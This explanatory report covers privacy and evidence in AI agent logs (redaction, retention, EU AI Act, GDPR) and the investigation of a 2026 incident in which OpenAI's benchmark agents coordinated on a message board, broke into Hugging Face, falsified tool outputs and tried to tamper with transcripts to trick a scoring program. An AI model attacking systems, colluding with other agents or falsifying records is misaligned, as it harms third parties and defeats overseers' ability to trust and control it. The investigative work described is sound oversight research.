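Agents can copy a secret into many log records. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, examined 45 sessions by one developer. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 log records from 16 of the sessions. Of those records, 44 were prompts typed by a person, and the rest were the agent's messages and tool arguments. The 208 most certain matches came from five distinct secrets. Sessions from one developer can't establish a rate for agents in general, but similar repetition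 is likely wherever a secret enters an agent's context.

Sensitive inferences are harder to search for because they may not appear in any input. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents combine fragments of private information into a sensitive conclusion. Across four models and 1,000 tasks, turning on written reasoning lowered the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. In some cases, however, the conclusion appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer, so checking the answers alone would have missed it.

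### Measured leakage in reasoning traces

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) created 20 fictional user profiles, each with 26 fields such as age and health conditions, and eight situations such as booking a restaurant table. They combined these into 4,160 prompts, each asking whether the model should share one field in one situation. They told eight reasoning models to use placeholders instead of the real values in their reasoning. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces still contained real private data. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders in 5.4% of its traces, and the other seven models did so in about 1% or less.

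When the researchers labelled 100 of the leaking traces, about three-quarters of the labels were for simple recall, such as writing down the user's age when asked about it. In three models, extending the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers about 10 percentage points more private on average, but raised the share of traces with private data by about 12 points. An agent's logs can therefore expose more private data even when its answers to customers reveal less.

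Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, placed three invented people's records in each model's instructions, with a rule that users could see only their own. A user then tried to get someone else's details. In the four model families that can reason in writing, 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly improve the results for any of them.

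Most of those requests were deliberate attempts to extract data, unlike an ordinary refund request. But Olmo 3 7B Think, a small open-weight model, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data, a result more relevant to the shop.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, gave six models 11 types of personal data and then asked the models to repeat the data, which a policy prohibited. The models revealed the data in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The step-by-step prompt also required a particular output format, so the reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

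Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, they report that instructions worked best on the strongest models, that weaker models needed fine-tuning, and that both methods greatly reduced exposure with little loss of usefulness. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since Green and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza tested open-weight models. A shop can check its own agent by planting invented details in test orders and searching the reasoning for them. It should be careful about fine-tuning, because penalising names in a reasoning trace trains the model on the text that auditors want to use as evidence.

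Removing the data from the stored copy avoids that problem. Green and colleagues also tried replacing private data in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer, which lowered usefulness by 8.1 points on average. Redacting the log after the answer is sent can't affect the answer, but it leaves the auditor with less information.

### A redaction that makes P1 undecidable

Suppose a customer requested a $150 refund on 5 April for an order delivered on 1 March, and the agent paid it. P2 does not apply to this amount, but the payment violated P1 because the request came 35 days after delivery. The shop's redaction software removes every date because some dates in customer messages are birthdays.

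| What the log keeps | Can an auditor decide P1? |
|---|---|
| Delivery 1 March, request 5 April | Yes, violated |
| Delivery [date], request [date] | No |
| Both dates removed, "interval: 35 days" added | Yes, if the software calculated it correctly |
| Delivery 12 February, request 19 March | Yes, violated |

In the second row, the log still contains every event, but an auditor cannot decide P1 from it because no entry preserves the interval. The third row records the result of the comparison, which solves this problem but requires the auditor to trust the software that made the comparison. In the last row, the software has moved both dates back by the same secret number of days. The auditor can still calculate the interval but can no longer tell from the dates which policy was in force, so the entry must also contain the policy version.

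In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of repair on three small data-processing workflows with invented customers. They introduced faults into 210 runs, such as fetching the wrong customer's records, and left another 30 clean. They then prepared each log for sharing in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read each version and could propose a repair, and the researchers reran the workflow to check the output. A separate program tried to identify the customer from 32 candidates.

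| Version of the log | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer singled out, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 65 |
| Emails, phone numbers and similar patterns removed | 140 | 225 |
| Customer fields removed | 140 | 221 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison results, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer" | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

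Twenty of the faulty runs gave correct output without any repair. Even allowing for that, the two ordinary forms of redaction did badly on both diagnosis and privacy. They removed what the diagnostic program needed to detect the wrong customer, but left in identifiers such as an encoded email address in a notification. The unredacted log contained the right customer's identity in all 240 runs. It looks safer than the redacted logs only because it also exposed other customers, which produced ties.

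A second, independently written program got 42 of 42 faulty runs right with pseudonyms and 39 with comparison results. Pseudonyms also let the reader make comparisons that nobody anticipated, which comparison results do not allow. However, in one of the three workflows, pseudonyms made it easier to tell that two logs concerned the same customer. The zeros in the table also depend on the test, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the matching program searched for.

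Metadata can also identify people. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could single out the customer in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 versions. Dropping seven counters from the version with comparison results stopped this attack without reducing the number of repairs the first diagnostic program made. In a refund log, someone who knows that a colleague returned a $240 coat on 5 April could use the amount and date to find the colleague's record.

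Even a refusal can reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza found that Qwen3 32B, when asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't. A log that kept only the outcomes would still contain evidence about the diagnosis.

### What each protection costs an auditor

| Method | How it works | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
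| Redaction before storage | Software removes the value before it writes the entry | The value is gone for good, and some rules may become undecidable |
| Reversible tokens | A code replaces the value, and a separate store links the code to the original | The auditor must ask authorised staff for the original and trust the link |
| Encryption with deletable keys | Deleting the key makes every copy unreadable | Nothing before deletion; all the encrypted content afterwards |
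| Short retention of content | The shop deletes reasoning after, say, 90 days and keeps decision records for years | P1 and P2 stay decidable, but the reasons for the proposal disappear |
| Logged access by role | Staff see only what their work requires, and each viewing creates an entry | Some delay, but no lost evidence |

Redaction before storage is the best choice for passwords and access keys, because no audit question depends on their values. Redaction is less reliable for names and illnesses in free text. Ahrend and colleagues compared five detectors, whose average recall ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. They define recall inconsistently but treat a higher figure as better detection. If a detector has an independent 85% chance of catching each mention, a name that appears ten times has only about a one in five chance of being removed completely. The best detector overall did very badly on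 DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

*Soei* found no credentials in its log after scrubbing, but the log keeps no message content, so there was little to find. A structured form has a similar advantage, because the shop can keep the dates and amount for years and delete the free text early.

Reversible tokens preserve links between entries. If a customer always has the same token, an auditor can still notice a refund that someone split to avoid P2, without learning the customer's name. The software has to create the tokens with a secret key. An ordinary hash of a nine-digit phone number offers little protection, because a computer testing a million values a second would try all billion possibilities in about 17 minutes.

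The same weakness affects the fingerprints that stay in a hash chain after the shop deletes the text. Anyone with the fingerprint of a short entry can hash likely guesses until one matches. To prevent this, the software can add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text.

Encryption leaves the operator in charge of the key. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* objects that the key holder is usually the party under audit, who can still read everything. The operator could also destroy inconvenient evidence by deleting a key and calling it routine privacy work. Recording each deletion in the log and requiring a second person to approve it would make this harder. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives the keys for individual events from one key for a whole period, so a deleted event key can be derived again while the period's key survives. A separate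 key for each customer would let the operator erase one customer's content and leave everyone else's readable.

Short retention suits reasoning text because the shop mostly uses it to diagnose recent faults. An auditor who opened the refund file after a year would find the dates, the amount and the refusal, but not the reasoning text needed to tell whether the agent had miscounted the days. To reduce this problem, the shop can keep the reasoning text longer for runs that a reviewer refused or a customer disputed.

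Access rules preserve the most evidence but also leave the most data for a thief to steal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that keeping everything does not make an agent accountable, and calls for limits on what records can be used for, role-based access, retention rules and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. In the refund shop, an engineer fixing a slow tool needs the spans but not the messages. An auditor could open the reasoning for one named case after giving a reason, and the access log would show who had read about the customer's hospital stay.

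### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that assesses loan applications could well be high-risk.

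An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. Many web pages still show the old date of August 2026.

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who develop the system | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
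| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

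Article 12 does not mention reasoning traces, so an operator can comply without storing any. It requires events to be logged, and a blocked payment or a reviewer's refusal is an event whether or not the reasons for it are recorded, although someone could argue that reasoning is sometimes relevant to identifying a risk. Article 12 also doesn't specify hash chains, signatures or any other protection against later edits.

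*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, describes the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6).

A deployer should not count on its model provider to keep logs for the six-month minimum. OpenAI, for example, normally deletes API inputs and outputs after 30 days. The deployer should also store reasoning traces separately from its event log. If automatically generated logs include the reasoning, a regulator might apply the six-month minimum to it too, even though nothing required the deployer to record it.

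### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 leaves most of the detail to technical standards, and the two main ones were still drafts in June 2026. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it specifies common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The second, prEN 18229-1, is its European counterpart and also covers transparency and human oversight.

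Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached the public enquiry stage, so neither was finished. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the name ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the German version a final draft.

A company that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. A draft gives no such presumption, and its requirements can change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), the earlier draft that members voted on until February, carries a warning to this effect. A logging software vendor that advertises compliance with either document should therefore tell buyers which draft it means.

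### Erasure and permanent records

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can often have their data erased, with exceptions such as records that the law requires or that the organisation needs for a legal claim. A shop could therefore keep the amount and date of a payment for its tax records after a customer asks for erasure, but it would struggle to justify keeping a remark about her hospital stay.

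Data protection rules apply even to logs kept for compliance. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) notes that the GDPR treats logging itself as processing of personal data. In 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. A record that a shop erased a customer's data should not contain that data. The date, a request number and the categories of data erased would usually be enough.

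Erasure also has to reach what the system derived from the original text. The shop may have extracted claims for a contradiction score, written a weekly report on refused refunds or stored a summary in the agent's memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which proposes a way to erase data from agent memory, calculates how often derived text would survive. If a summary draws on f messages and users ask to forget a share p of all messages, then

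chance that the summary survives ≈ (1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and a summary of 200 messages has a 13% chance. Summaries of single runs are therefore much more likely to survive than weekly summaries. For this to work, every derived record has to identify its sources.

Erasure conflicts most sharply with blockchains, because nobody can easily remove an entry. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. In its summary of the 2025 draft, the EDPB advised against storing personal data in a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. Mondaq's *Blockchain and GDPR* reports that the draft recommended keeping identifiable data elsewhere and putting only references or keyed hashes on the chain.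 Where deletion is impossible, the operator could erase the data held off the chain or destroy the encryption keys.

The same design works for an ordinary hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, clears the encrypted contents of old entries and records the deletion in a new entry. The hashes cover the decisions and a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted text, so the chain still verifies. An auditor could confirm that the governor escalated the $240 refund, even though the customer's message is gone.

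The law is less clear on whether key deletion counts as erasure. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the final guidelines for not explaining further when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. *Agent Flight Recorder* presents key deletion as an operational measure and does not claim that it satisfies the GDPR. The shop should delete the encrypted text wherever it can and rely on key deletion mainly for backups it cannot rewrite.

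Corrections fit a permanent log more easily, since a new entry can correct an old one. Perez-Taboada, who co-wrote a summary of the draft guidelines, describes this as the normal method on a blockchain. Slaughter and May add that, under the final version, correcting a record may sometimes require erasing the old data. A false note that the neighbour stole the parcel might be such a case, because a later correction would leave the accusation in the log.

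### When a court stops the deletions

A court can override a deletion schedule. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered it to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. In its objection, OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented, and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025).

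Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court refused to reconsider a few days later because it thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. On 9 October, it approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve data from listed accounts.

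Some conversations that users had deleted therefore remained in storage after the order ended. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data from April to September 2025, and only to meet legal obligations. When OpenAI updated the page on 22 October, it had not given the data to the newspaper or the court. Customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or replies.

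An operator of governed agents can't go that far, since it needs its decision records, but it can avoid storing reasoning text it has no use for. It should treat the end of its retention period as the earliest date on which data may be deleted, since a lawsuit can extend the period. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, so that a dispute over one refund doesn't stop the deletion of every customer's data. If the shop erases content by deleting keys, the pause has to cover the key store as well. Otherwise a scheduled job could delete the keys and leave the encrypted evidence unreadable.

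## What investigators have learned from agent logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators had to work out from records what had happened and why, as the auditor did in the refund case, but they had over a thousand runs to read instead of one.

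Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### What the outside team received

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Its two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run.

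| Record | What the team had | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Full reasoning traces, in the transcripts | Short stretches missing from most runs |
| Tool calls | Commands and outputs, in the transcripts | No times for individual actions; some false outputs |
| Messages | 1.2 million entries, which made up the 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent through other channels |
| Network logs | Not among its main sources | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

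About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI restricted after the incident, so the team couldn't test explanations by rerunning those agents with different instructions.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited the team to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The team paraphrased other excerpts, so readers can't check those against the original wording. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals marked in the report.

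OpenAI also set the period under review. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled earlier warnings, so the account of those warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

### Checking for missing transcripts

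OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection missed, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the agent responsible for only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the agent for six, and a larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

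For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. It concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and recorded a little over 90% of that activity. Because the sample had only 100 messages, the share from those agents could be slightly below 95%.

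The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so each message on the board pointed to an action that should appear in some transcript. The check can't count agents that never posted.

The fuller set also changed the findings. The team did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified some tool outputs. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name.

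### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. The team looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, such as in a command's output, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and, twenty steps later, 14:10, the method places the fifth step at 14:02:30.

To test the method, the team hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weak guide to accuracy over long stretches without any. The estimates can show how the attack grew over a day, but they can't always show which of two agents acted first.

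Other gaps were harder to fill. The agents' working environments sometimes reset and lost recent activity. The team estimates that these resets erased the records of 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The team suspects that an outside process ended the runs but doesn't know why. A log field recording why each run ended could have answered this.

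### Four ways to search the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. One person would need roughly 150 hours to read three million tokens at an ordinary speed, so the team used software for most of the reading.

A fixed query matches an exact pattern of characters. It is fast, repeatable and suited to stable labels such as the board's address, but it works less well when the wording varies. The team used a set of queries to find automatic reports that agents had set up to learn about the benchmark's scoring program. The queries returned 351 messages, and the team expects most of them to be false positives.

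The team used a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find behaviour with no fixed wording. It read the whole collection in twelve passes, each looking for one kind of behaviour, and listed relevant entries with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. The results depended heavily on how the behaviour was defined. The final pass found clear interest in tampering with transcripts among at least 20% of agents, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

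The judge also produced false positives and false negatives. When it looked for agents that had considered alerting a person, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early pass for deception missed the falsified tool outputs, and a later pass for tampering found them in 96 transcripts but missed several other cases, so 96 is a minimum.

Grouping records by purpose helps when investigators don't yet have a full list of what to look for. An analysis agent refined the team's rough notes against the messages to produce 56 categories of work. A second model then sorted the messages into these categories, but it couldn't reliably separate attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program, so the team merged the two in its charts.

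In an agent-led search, a model chooses which records to open next. The team gave questions to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often divided the work among sub-agents and together wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data behind an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigating agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. When an agent submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, one investigating agent described the change without making clear that this was deceptive.

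GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. Checking the analysis by hand was difficult because short excerpts made little sense without context. Even so, the team could not have covered this much material in six days without the analysis agents. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, which would be far too expensive for routine audits.

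### Motive and coordination

Hugging Face did its own investigation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent he studied was mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. OpenAI's report also describes the agents as looking for solutions.

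Wijk and colleagues used the reasoning traces and reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had found another way to produce the right answer, but believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject the answer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

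An analysis agent classified the stated aims of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Stated aim | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to pick one main aim for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The team didn't inspect these labels closely. It also warns that the two aims overlap, since an agent might read another run to learn how scoring worked. The figures suggest that the scoring program was the leading motive, but they don't show that Hugging Face was wrong about the search for answers.

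An agent's stated reasons can omit the real causes of its behavior, so evidence from outside its reasoning is valuable. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This finding comes from task identifiers and scores. It supports the view that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but it doesn't help separate the two motives.

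The reasoning traces were most useful for explaining why agents tampered with their transcripts. Agents that gave a reason said they were trying to trick the scoring program. An investigator who saw only the commands could easily conclude that the agents were hiding from people. The team found only rare and weak signs of attempts to evade human detection, though it can't rule out that its searches missed stronger cases.

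The evidence of coordination is stronger because it doesn't depend on stated motives. A message on the board shows that an agent made a request, and the recipient's transcript shows whether it read and acted on it. The team linked the two and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with a single coordinator, directly or through others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

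It is less clear how well the agents' rules worked. Agents could veto each other's plans, and some vetoes stopped an action. But one agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. A log entry reading "no veto" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown whether the other agents consented.

### False outputs in genuine transcripts

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused before exiting. But the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the command had returned immediately.

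The agents had interfered with the command's execution, so the result was already false when it reached the transcript, and a hash chain would not have detected it. A separate record of which commands actually ran could have exposed it, and exact times for each action would have revealed the missing pause.

All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but as of 13 July the team had found no successful attempt.

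OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. This appears to conflict with the outside team's finding. OpenAI's monitors may read a different record from the transcripts it shared, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report. The outside team had not seen that report before publishing its own.

Agents could also have edited the message board, because they had gained enough access to the underlying system before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The team saw only failed attempts to change messages and thinks serious alteration is unlikely. Sending a copy elsewhere each day would have reduced the uncertainty.

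### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the intrusion of 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Agents were still using a board a month later |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
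| 5 July | An alert after an outage, which led responders to a compromised internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Responders examining the log had identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know of it or grasp its significance.

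Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two organisations had separate logs, but these shared identifiers allowed them to recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

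OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. In one training run, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly level, so a dashboard that tracked only the overall rate would not have shown the rise.

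OpenAI also replayed some runs from the incident through auto-review, a governor in its coding product that checks tool calls needing extra permissions. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging, but a test on runs already known to be bad can't show how many harmless actions auto-review would stop.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A single register of the events of May, June and early July might have made the repeated use of message boards easier to notice.

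### The fields that mattered most

| Field | What it settled, or could have settled | Available to the outside team? |
|---|---|---|
| Author and reader of each message | Who gave work to whom, and who acted on it | Yes, after tracing |
| Reasoning trace | Why agents tampered with their transcripts | Yes |
| Time of each action | Who acted first | Only as estimates |
| Reason a run ended | Why the coordinators stopped together | No |
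| Separate record of executed commands | Whether a tool output was genuine | Not among its main sources |

The time of each action and the reason a run ended would take only a few bytes each to record.

### Contradiction metrics in the investigation

Wijk and colleagues describe no contradiction metric in their methods, and OpenAI mentions none in its account of reviewing past reasoning. Such a metric would probably have done little to expose the main misconduct. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One gave a reason that was bad but contained no contradiction: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

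Comparing claims from different sources looks more promising. The "SPOOFTEST" output conflicted with the command beside it, and the harmless description of the malicious code change conflicted with the code. But a program can't predict the output of most commands, and where it can, a careful falsification would match the prediction. The outside team did not test this kind of check, so its miss and false-alarm rates on these transcripts are unknown.
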